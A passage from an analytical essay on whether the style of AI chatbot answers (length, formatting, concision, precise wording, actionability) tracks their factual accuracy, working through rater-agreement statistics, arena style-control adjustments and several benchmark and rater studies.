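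### Two experts, one answer

Each correlation so far compares scores that one person gave to one answer, so a halo effect would inflate all of them.

Two experts graded every answer, so comparing their scores shows how much the scores depended on the grader. Their rubric scores correlated at only 0.29. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.52, presumably because a checklist question like "Does it quantify capital spending?" leaves less room for taste than a rubric question like "Is the logic sound?"

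Treat each score as the sum of what the answer deserves and an error peculiar to the expert. Call the agreement between experts $r_R$ for the rubric and $r_K$ for the checklist. Let $\rho_T$ be the correlation between what answers deserve on the two instruments, and $\rho_E$ the correlation between one expert's errors on them. The correlation between one expert's two scores is then

$$r_{RK} = \rho_T\sqrt{r_R\, r_K} + \rho_E\sqrt{(1-r_R)(1-r_K)}.$$

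If the errors are independent, $\rho_E$ is zero and the second term disappears. The first term is largest when $\rho_T$ is 1, meaning that the answers deserve exactly matching scores on both instruments. The correlation is then $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.52}$, or about 0.39, which is the ceiling here, as 0.59 is for the Turkish dental answers.

The observed correlation is 0.69. To estimate what a correlation would be without noise, statisticians often reverse this calculation and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for its own measurements. Dividing 0.69 this way gives about 1.8, but no correlation can exceed 1, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

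The assumption most likely to be wrong is that an expert's errors on the two instruments are independent. Even if the scores that answers deserve on the two instruments were perfectly correlated ($\rho_T = 1$), the equation requires the errors to correlate at 0.52 to produce the observed 0.69. If the errors were instead perfectly correlated, $\rho_T$ would still have to be at least 0.27. So on this model, experts' impressions from one instrument influenced their ratings on the other, and the deserved scores were also related, though that relation could be anywhere from weak to perfect.

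"Error" in this calculation means anything that one expert doesn't share with the other, and a halo is only one possible source. Harsh grading could be another, but it doesn't fit the rankings, because an expert who gives low scores on everything has no reason to change the order of the six answers to a question. Arnal and colleagues compared orderings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.68 between the same expert's rubric and checklist orders. Between two experts, it was 0.43 for checklist orders and 0.35 for rubric orders. An expert's rubric order therefore predicts that expert's checklist order better than a colleague's checklist order does.

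The experts may also have disagreed for good reasons. One may know German labour law and the other retail finance, and each may be right about the part they know. Treating all such disagreement as noise would make the ceiling too low. Industrial psychologists have argued for years about the same problem in supervisors' ratings of employees. They usually estimate that two supervisors' ratings of the same person's performance correlate at 0.52, based on 40 samples and 14,650 people. Critics call this estimate too low to use in correcting for rater disagreement, while Shen (2014) replies that it can be tested like any other empirical finding. In EuroExec's case, though, the correction would have to be very large. If the checklist's reliability is 0.52, the rubric's would have to be 0.92, more than three times the agreement the experts showed, for independent errors to allow a correlation of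 0.69.

The two experts who graded the grocery memo, for example, almost agreed on the checklist, finding that it met 2 and 1.5 of the 8 items, but their average rubric scores were 4.2 and 1.8. The first expert gave it 5 for domain, 5 for actionability and 5 for communication, and the second gave it 3, 2 and 2. The first apparently thought the memo excellent in nearly every respect while recording that it left out most of what the question's author wanted.

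It would help to correlate one expert's rubric with the other expert's checklist, because this would remove the effect of any impression that only one of them had. Arnal and colleagues have the data to do this but don't report the result. If the model above is right, the correlation should be between about 0.11 and 0.39.

### What remains after the halo

Averaging over many gradings removes most of the individual experts' quirks, so the comparison between models is more reliable. Arnal and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, fill in the checklist separately.

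| Model | Rubric score, experts | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, DeepSeek v4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

All three columns put the six models in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of six models would match exactly one time in 720. The experts' average rubric scores correlate at about 0.98 with either set of checklist scores. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, and DeepSeek v4-Pro may also favour a well-written answer. The rubric score also isn't a pure style rating, because it includes the marks for facts and reasoning. The communication marks are the closest to a pure style rating, and GPT-5.5's marks there don't fit the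 order of the other scores.

Research on job performance supports the idea that a halo effect and a common cause can both affect the same ratings. Supervisors who rate an employee highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on others, either because some people are good at most of their job or because one good impression influences the other ratings, which is the halo effect. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies to separate these explanations. A general factor remained after they controlled for halo and three other kinds of measurement error.

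Nobody has done the same for ratings of AI writing, and it would be hard to do well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, reports that high correlations between raw scores for different traits mostly reflect real differences in ability and don't demonstrate a halo by themselves. The measured size of a halo also seems to depend a lot on the method. After adjusting for ability, the researchers found halo scores between 0.00 and 0.26 for human graders when they calibrated on humans only, and between 0.36 and 0.59 for the same graders when they calibrated on humans and models together.

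### Taking style out of the votes

Preference votes allow a different test, which doesn't rely on anyone scoring accuracy. If style is only a distraction, removing its influence from a vote-based ranking should bring the ranking closer to independent measures of the models' ability. If style is a sign of ability, removing its influence should not bring the ranking closer to those measures and may move it further away.

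Style control, a method for removing the effect of style from ratings, came out of a dispute about OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the summer of 2024, this small, cheap model reached the top few places on Chatbot Arena, above models that most specialists thought more capable. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at some of its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's use of lists with many line breaks and to Claude's tendency to refuse requests.

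In August, the site's operators responded with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which added the four style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. The difference in length is $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, which LMSYS then rescaled to a standard spread. Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the answers' combined length. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

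Length had the largest weight, 0.249. For models of the same strength, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had about 28% higher odds of winning. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists and the formula can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for length. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from joint 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

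This seemed to work, since two small models fell and larger ones rose. But LMSYS warned that length might be correlated with quality. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard problem will produce a longer and probably better answer. The formula would then attribute votes to length when the reasoning was why people preferred the answer. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) gave the same warning in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the method to tone, since friendlier answers may also be better.

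*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted ranking as an estimate of what voters would prefer if every model had the same style. That makes sense if a model could adopt another model's style without changing its own substance. Anyone who thinks style and substance have a common cause will doubt that this is always possible, because a model can't write a good list of steps it hasn't learned.

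### 137,293 French votes

Arena made the adjusted ranking its default view in May 2025. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether the adjustment makes the ranking a better guide to ability, using data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Zilinskas works on the platform, and the other two are at Université Paris Dauphine. They collected 137,293 votes in French in which the voter chose a winner, and reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting. The main analysis covers 116 models.

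They then compared three rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The first was the raw ranking, the second adjusted for formatting, and the third also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the arena and the benchmark put the models in the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and the rest cover mathematics, programming and reasoning.

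| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all measured style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
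| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ratings' correlation with all seven benchmarks. Adjusting for everything lowered it for six, and the result for the exception, Aider Polyglot, is based on ten models. If style were only a distraction, one would expect these adjustments to raise the correlations.

The differences are small, though, and the 95% interval for every one includes zero. All seven are falls, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the same models appear in several rows. For the Epoch index, adjusting for formatting produced a change of −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The safest conclusion is that a large improvement is unlikely, at least among the 38 models with a match.

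Those 38 don't include some of the models whose ranks changed most. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither model has a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the comparison can't confirm that the adjusted order is more accurate, though many people would find it more believable.

A smaller experiment had nearly the same result. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then collected votes on the results. The chatbots' ratings correlated with their progress on benchmarks at 0.73 before style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, and at 0.72 after it. All ten chatbots had the same number of parameters, so a mixture of small and large models can't explain the correlation. Voters clearly cared about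 presentation too, since the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but adjusting for length and formatting barely changed how well the ratings tracked benchmark performance.

The ratings' correlation with benchmark scores varied widely, from 0.77 for GPQA to 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. The model with the best score in one of those competitions ranked eighth of ten among voters. It reasoned at length before answering, and visitors to the arena, who couldn't see the reasoning, sometimes got a short or forced reply. Huang and colleagues conclude that people judged whole answers to their own questions and preferred complete, detailed ones, while most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format.

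### What the French voters liked

Zilinskas and colleagues also estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning between models of equal strength. Among the formatting features, bold text had the strongest association. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, or about a 54% chance instead of 50% in an otherwise even contest. When they also accounted for length and language, the increase in odds fell to 11.0%. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds.

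Vocabulary variety had a larger association, at 16.8%. It is measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, so lengthening an answer doesn't automatically change it. It is probably the closest of their measures to precision of wording, since technical and topic-specific terms raise it. Names alone don't explain the result, because the association was still 13.3% without capitalised words. But using more synonyms would also raise the score, and nobody checked whether the varied words were the right ones.

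Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This fits the idea that voters want complete answers better than the idea that they simply like long ones, because a short answer is more likely to be missing something that a few more sentences could add.

Much of the pattern came from differences between models. The association was 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary variety before controlling for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% and 16.8% after. Models that win often also tend to use more formatting. The correlation between a model's average use of bold, lists and headers and its raw rating was 0.60. Either a common cause or a preference for bold text among raters would produce this pattern between models.

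Splitting the models into three tiers by raw rating doesn't resolve this.

| Tier | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −5.4% | +13.7% | +13.5% |
| Middle | +8.8% | +1.0% | +12.2% |
| Bottom | +13.8% | +10.5% | +20.3% |

Bold text was most strongly associated with winning in the bottom tier. Voters may rely on appearance when neither answer has much else to recommend it. Or weak models may differ more in ability, with the better of two weak models being more able to organise an answer. Lists were associated with winning in the bottom tier and losing in the top one, while headers showed no steady trend. The tiers and the associations were also calculated from the same votes, so a model that won votes through formatting may be in a higher tier because of it.

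### Why the votes can't decide

Zilinskas and colleagues see two possible interpretations of their results. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, stronger models may structure their answers more clearly as part of answering better, in which case style control removes information about quality.

The adjustment didn't improve agreement with benchmarks, which seems to favour the second reading, but a pure bias could produce the same result. If the companies with the most capable models also train them to use plenty of bold text and headers because they know voters like it, the bias would raise capable models in the raw ranking and make it agree better with benchmarks. Removing the bias would then lower the agreement, even if no vote had depended on the quality of the formatting. The correlation of 0.60 between formatting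 and raw rating makes this plausible. The correlation fell to 0.46 after style control, but ratings from the same votes can't show whether the part that disappeared was bias or quality.

The results by conversation length hint at the opposite. When the formula included all the measured features, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 3.1% after several. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This pattern would fit if bold text made a good first impression that faded once voters had more to judge. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits.

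The benchmarks also measure how well a model can solve set problems, while voters judge its answers to their own questions. Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, they would show only a correlation across models.

An arena could separate the two readings only by showing voters the same content with randomly assigned formatting, as in the crossed experiments on fluent and curt chatbots. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such a trial.

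## The view that concision, precision and actionability each relate to accuracy differently

GPT-5.5 gave some of the best advice in EuroExec but used too many words, which fits neither of the first two views well. It fits better with a third view, that "style" covers several writing habits, each of which relates to factual accuracy in its own way or not at all.

If so, a single style score can hide a lot. Suppose that ratings of concision, precision of wording and actionability are unrelated to one another, vary by the same amount, and correlate with correctness at $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Their average then correlates with correctness at

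$$r = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

If concision correlated with accuracy at −0.3, and precision and actionability each at 0.3 (invented values), the average of the three ratings would correlate with accuracy at only 0.17. Any one of the ratings would predict accuracy better, though for concision a lower rating would predict higher accuracy. A company that asked its raters only "How well written is this?" would conclude that style has little to do with accuracy.

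### Fewer claims, fewer mistakes

Concise answers should be more likely to be free of errors, because they usually make fewer claims. If each of $n$ claims is true with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains no error is $p^n$. At a factual precision of 95%, that chance is $0.95^5$, or 77%, for an answer with 5 claims, and $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, for an answer with 20.

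But both answers have the same factual precision, 95%. On average, the 20-claim answer contains 19 true claims and one false one, while the 5-claim answer contains 4.75 true claims and 0.25 false ones. Which is better depends on what the reader needs. If 15 of the 20 claims are padding that the reader skips, there is a 77% chance that the 5 that matter are all true. If good advice on the subject takes 8 points, an answer with 5 claims is incomplete even if all of them are true.

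Errors probably aren't independent either. A model that confuses two drugs in its first sentence is likely to get the dose and side effects wrong too. If the claims in an answer were always all true or all false, both answers would be free of error 95% of the time, whatever their length. Real answers presumably fall between that extreme and full independence, so the true gap is probably smaller than the one between 77% and 36%.

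### Longer answers about Colombian law

Some studies have found that longer answers score higher for correctness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, none of which could search the web, 737 questions that needed a written answer. Two language models then compared each answer with one written by people with legal training and reviewed by experts. Models that wrote more tended to score higher for correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Here are the three wordiest models that Manrique and colleagues single out, and the tersest of the 15.

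| Model | Average length (words) | Correctness (0–1) | Relevancy (0–1) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 0.428 | 0.742 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 137 | 0.451 | 0.792 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 132 | 0.447 | 0.758 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 0.340 | 0.824 | 67.2% |

The scoring method explains some of this. Three-quarters of the correctness score is a measure called $F_1$,

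$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports, and $R$ is the share of the reference's claims that the answer includes. Suppose the reference makes 10 claims. An answer with 5 claims, all of which match, has $P = 1$, $R = 0.5$ and an $F_1$ of 0.67. An answer with 10 claims, 8 that match and 2 that are wrong, has $P = R = 0.8$ and an $F_1$ of 0.80. The longer answer wins even though it contains two errors and the shorter one contains none. Pure padding doesn't help, because claims that aren't in the reference lower $P$, but a fuller answer can afford some mistakes. Like the dentists' scale for clinical accuracy, the score mixes truth with completeness.

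Is the link with length only a product of the scoring, then? The multiple-choice results suggest not. The same 15 models also answered 305 multiple-choice questions, where writing more earns nothing, and their ranking there correlated at 0.94 with their ranking for written answers. Those two correlations limit what the third can be. If $L$ is length, $C$ is correctness in written answers and $M$ is multiple-choice accuracy, then

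$$r_{LM} \ge r_{LC}\,r_{CM} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{LC}^2)(1 - r_{CM}^2)},$$

which comes to about 0.52. So the models that wrote longer answers must also have tended to pick more of the right options. Across these models length was a sign of knowledge, which is what Manrique and colleagues mean when they say that stronger models write more.

For someone reading a single answer, length is a much weaker clue. Across all 11,055 written answers, it correlated with correctness at only 0.21, and even that figure mixes different models and kinds of question. Answers to the 55 questions that called for a full legal analysis were both longer than the rest (308 words on average against 91) and more correct (0.475 against 0.364). Manrique and colleagues don't report the correlation between length and correctness within each model.

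Relevancy is an automated score for how directly an answer addresses the question, which is close to one part of concision, staying focused. Within models, the correlation between relevancy and correctness averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.04 to 0.25. Between models it was −0.46, though with only 15 models that could be chance. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevancy score and one of the lower correctness scores.

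No person rated concision in this study, and none of the answers were very long. The instructions for most questions asked for three to five sentences. The results suggest that a fuller short answer is somewhat more likely to be right than a sparse one, but we can't infer from them whether a 2,000-word reply is better than a 500-word one.

### How much people care about brevity

Concision may also have little influence on which answer people choose. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) showed 102 people pairs of AI replies to personal dilemmas, such as a falling-out with a close friend. Participants chose the better reply, then ticked the statements that applied to it. They marked the chosen reply as suggesting actionable steps 55.1% of the time, as clear 52.9% of the time and as concise only 15.9% of the time.

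The gap probably exaggerates their indifference to length. The statement on the form was that the best response was "less verbose" than the other reply, whereas both replies in a pair can suggest actionable steps. The models also had a limit of 250 words, and most of them wrote nearly that much, so the replies often differed little in length. Nobody measured accuracy, and it's hard to say what an accurate reply would be to someone whose friend has stopped speaking to them.

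Zhao and colleagues also had 20 language models judge the replies and explain their choices. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, "more actionable" was the most common reason, "more comprehensive" came second and "less verbose" ninth. Judges were less likely to cite brevity when they cited comprehensiveness (a correlation of −0.28) or, more weakly, when they cited a greater number of suggestions (−0.14). This makes sense because practical steps take up space. A model trained to score well with judges like these will tend to give more advice in more words, whether or not that makes it more accurate.

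### Exact figures and numbered articles

Precise wording has a cost that concision doesn't. A specific claim can never be more likely to be true than a vaguer claim that follows from it. If $S$ is the specific claim and $V$ the vaguer one,

$$P(S) \le P(V).$$

One of the Colombian questions is when the country's free trade agreement with the United States came into force. "On 15 May 2012" is correct, but so is "in 2012", and every model that can give the correct day can also give the correct year. A model that might get the day wrong can avoid lowering its factual precision by giving only the year.

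Precise wording is evidence of accuracy only if a model tends to give details when it has the facts. If it always gives details, a precise answer simply contains more claims that could be wrong.

In Manrique and colleagues' test, the instructions told the models to name the statute, article or ruling behind each answer. GPT-5.4 then checked the 5,140 citations that included a number in the answers to 350 of the questions. It judged that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a law that doesn't exist. A three-person legal team checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4 itself, even though an article number looks equally precise from either model.

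The models also did worst on questions that required one exact detail. Their average correctness was 0.24 when naming the judge or court that decided a case and 0.28 when saying whether a rule existed, compared with 0.51 when explaining the difference between two legal concepts. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for a judge's name or an article number. Some of those rulings and laws were recent, so they may not have been in the models' training data.

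On the other hand, a precise claim is easier to check. Anyone can look up Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022 and see whether it sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. A vague claim such as "The law sets certain requirements" can't be checked that way, and it is of little use. So precise wording makes errors easier to find, but the experiments on concrete language suggest that it also makes claims more believable to readers who don't check them.

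### Citations that voters may not open

Votes on chatbots that search the web suggest that many people are in the second group. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such chatbots, which cite what they find. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as LMSYS had done for formatting, and found that answers with more citations won more often.

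To check the quality of the citations, a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each one, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival had about 33% higher odds of winning (a weight of 0.285). For irrelevant citations, the odds were about 31% higher (a weight of 0.273). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

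A source seems to have helped an answer about as much when it was irrelevant to the claim as when it supported the claim. This doesn't mean that voters were choosing falsehoods, since a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in ways they didn't measure.

In a more encouraging comparison, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they couldn't sway voters. Over 544 votes neither version had a clear lead, but voters preferred the one with search when they had asked for a fact. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to its precise data, dates and names. The search that supplied these details presumably also made the answers more accurate, so voters could have been rewarding accuracy,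 precision or both.

Experts may treat citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two existing sets of votes on AI answers to scientific questions. One has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the other has 169 by 31 annotators at PhD level. Both groups could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations in an answer from their variety, which they measured as

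$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations of the same paper give a variety of 0, and one citation each of four papers gives 2. The figures below are the changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when it has one standard deviation more of each feature than its rival.

| Feature | 12,249 comparisons | 169 comparisons |
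|---|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The experts liked a variety of sources but not a larger number of citations, whereas the public voters seemed to like more citations. These results may not conflict, because when variety is held constant, an additional citation often repeats a source the answer has already cited, and Miroyan and colleagues didn't count repeated sources separately from new ones.

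A mismatch is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites, so readers can spot one without opening a source. The penalty for mismatches shows that at least some of the experts looked at the references carefully enough to notice that something was missing. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the experts also noticed when a source failed to support a claim, which is the more common problem in the Colombian answers.

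### Advice that is easy to follow

Actionability is connected to knowledge because a writer has to know the steps to put them in order. But false steps can be just as easy to follow, as in the nosebleed example.

An answer can also score well on actionability by giving generic advice. "See a dentist if the pain doesn't go away" names an action and addresses the reader directly, and it is hardly ever wrong. A cautious model can add a sentence like this to almost any answer about teeth. Actionability may then correlate with factual correctness simply because the advice is too general to be false. Such advice wouldn't score as well in EuroExec, where the actionability score also took account of specific values, dates and tools.

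In the dental study by Ispir and colleagues, the four chatbots had these average scores, listed here in order of accuracy.

| Chatbot | Clinical accuracy (1–5) | Actionability | Understandability | Readability formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.19 | 79.3% | 78.8% | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.10 | 76.6% | 76.1% | 56.2 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.00 | 77.6% | 78.4% | 54.7 |
| Grok 3 | 3.90 | 73.9% | 75.5% | 56.6 |

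The rank correlation between accuracy and actionability is 0.8, but with only four chatbots this is weak evidence of a link. Four chatbots can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those would match the accuracy ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. A halo effect could also have contributed, especially as there was no formal procedure to hide which chatbot had written an answer.

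Another doubt is that one failed answer may have distorted DeepSeek's results. The standard deviation for actionability was only 2.9 points for Gemini but 14.2 for DeepSeek, whose accuracy scores also varied the most. One answer scoring 0% for actionability and 1 for accuracy would produce almost exactly DeepSeek's averages and standard deviations if its other 32 answers scored about 79% and 4.2. If this happened, that one answer put DeepSeek behind ChatGPT on actionability. It would also create a strong correlation between actionability and accuracy across DeepSeek's answers, but only because an answer that fails completely fails on everything. Raters can spot such an answer without help, but they need a clue to the errors in answers that look fine, and Gemini's actionability scores hardly varied enough to provide one.

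The strongest correlation in these health studies, 0.853, is between PEMAT checklist scores and overall quality scores, and doesn't involve accuracy. It comes from *Artificial intelligence chatbots as information sources for herpes zoster* (Zhang, Tong and Yang, 2026), which collected 100 answers about shingles from five chatbots. Two pharmacists scored each answer on the checklist and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third expert helped settle disagreements.

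Overall quality isn't accuracy, however, and Zhang and colleagues state that neither score measured factual accuracy against an outside standard. Ispir and colleagues define the quality scale in terms of organisation, flow, clarity and usefulness to patients, which make up much of what the PEMAT checklist covers. Because the two ratings are so similar and the same pharmacists gave both, a high correlation between them is not surprising. The checklist score was also a raw total of all 24 items, only 7 of which concern actionability, so the result provides little evidence about actionability in particular.

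Neither team reports the correlation between actionability and accuracy across individual answers. Ispir and colleagues could calculate it from their 132 pairs of scores, though the dentists' poor agreement on accuracy would make the result uncertain.

### What a readability formula can't see

Both health studies also used readability formulas, which are easy to confuse with ratings of style. Nobody rates anything when a program applies a formula. The best-known one, Flesch Reading Ease, is

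$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and a higher score means easier reading. The false nosebleed answer has 21 words, 2 sentences and 24 syllables, so it scores about 99, which is very easy. The corrected answer has the same number of each and gets the same score. So would either answer if someone shuffled the words within each sentence.

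Readability formulas and human ratings can differ on the same text. The dentists gave Gemini the highest average for understandability, but its answers scored as the hardest to read on a formula designed for Turkish. Gemini also led on accuracy, so the rank correlation between formula scores and accuracy is negative. It is −0.8, compared with +0.8 for actionability, and is just as likely to be due to chance. The shingles answers, which were in English, show no simple pattern. GPT-5 had the highest Flesch score and the highest quality score, but Gemini's answers were easier to read than those of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, and scored lower on quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that quality and readability are relatively independent.

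In the Colombian study, the correlation between reading ease and correctness across 15 models was −0.31 after Manrique and colleagues controlled for length, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models. Before that control, denser prose had seemed to go with more correct answers. The human reference answers suggest that a readability formula is a poor guide to correctness because, unlike a rater, it can't allow for the difficulty of the question. On the simplest of the short-answer questions, the reference answers were much easier to read than the models' answers (52.5 against 42.8 on a Spanish version of the Flesch scale), but on the most complex, the two were nearly the same (37.7 against 37.4). People who knew the answer used harder language only when the question required it.

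### The three qualities compared

The evidence on concision includes word counts but no human ratings. For precision of wording, it includes citations but few other details, and for actionability, it includes human ratings but no independent check of the facts.

| Quality | Why it might track correctness | Why it might not | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | Fewer claims mean fewer chances to be wrong. | A short answer may leave out something essential, and models that know more may write more. | Models with longer answers were more correct (0.78), but the link across single answers was weak (0.21), as Manrique and colleagues found. |
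| Precision of wording | A writer who knows the facts can be specific, and readers can check specific claims. | Specific claims are harder to get right and may convince people who don't check. | Only 53.2% of numbered legal citations were correct in the test by Manrique and colleagues. Irrelevant citations went with winning votes about as much as supporting ones did, according to Miroyan and colleagues. |
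| Actionability | Putting steps in the right order takes knowledge. | False steps can be just as clear, and general advice scores well at little risk. | The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.8 across the four chatbots that Ispir and colleagues tested, but the same dentists scored both. |

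## Whether raters can judge facts apart from style

When a rater gives an answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy, the score may depend on the facts, on the writing, or on both. A simple model of the accuracy score $f$ is

$$f = \alpha c + \beta s + e,$$

where $c$ is how correct the answer is, $s$ is how well it is written and $e$ is everything else. If $\alpha$ is large and $\beta$ is close to zero, raters can judge facts apart from style, and good writing need not mislead them. If $\beta$ is large, accuracy scores are partly style scores, and the two will correlate even where style and correctness are unrelated.

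In these terms, $\alpha$ corresponds to the truth gap. Style outweighs errors if $\beta$ is large and $\alpha$ is not, and it hides errors if $\alpha$ shrinks as the writing improves.

### Cautious and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the founding test for chatbots in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to change the tone. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. The other two were to use very simple or very technical language.

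Paid workers recruited through the website Prolific checked 1,500 of these answers for seven kinds of error without seeing the instructions. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked about 300 answers themselves. The figures below are the shares of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
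| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd ranked the first three rows in the reverse order of the careful check, finding the fewest errors in assertive answers, which actually had the most. The crowd's figure is 57% of the careful one for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no special instruction and 9% for assertive ones. These ratios are rough, because the crowd marked many more answers and some of its marks were probably mistaken. But they suggest that $\alpha$ was smaller for assertive text, as we would expect if style hides errors. Wu and Aji's figures on length did not show this pattern.

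The experiment has some weaknesses. The models wrote new answers for each tone, so the content changed along with the style. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so their errors may have been easier to find. The careful check was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who checked the answers had also designed the experiment and knew what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

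Haste probably explains many of the missed errors. Workers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. The median worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Haste alone doesn't explain why the crowd did worst on assertive answers, though, since the pay was the same for every tone.

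Technical language made little difference to how the crowd marked factual errors, but it did seem to affect how they marked repetition, which raters can spot without looking anything up. The careful check found repetition in 15.2% of the technical answers and 10.5% of the assertive ones, while the crowd reported it in 3.2% and 1.2%. Repetition makes an answer less concise, so tone may distort ratings of concision as well as accuracy.

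### What an overall score leaves out

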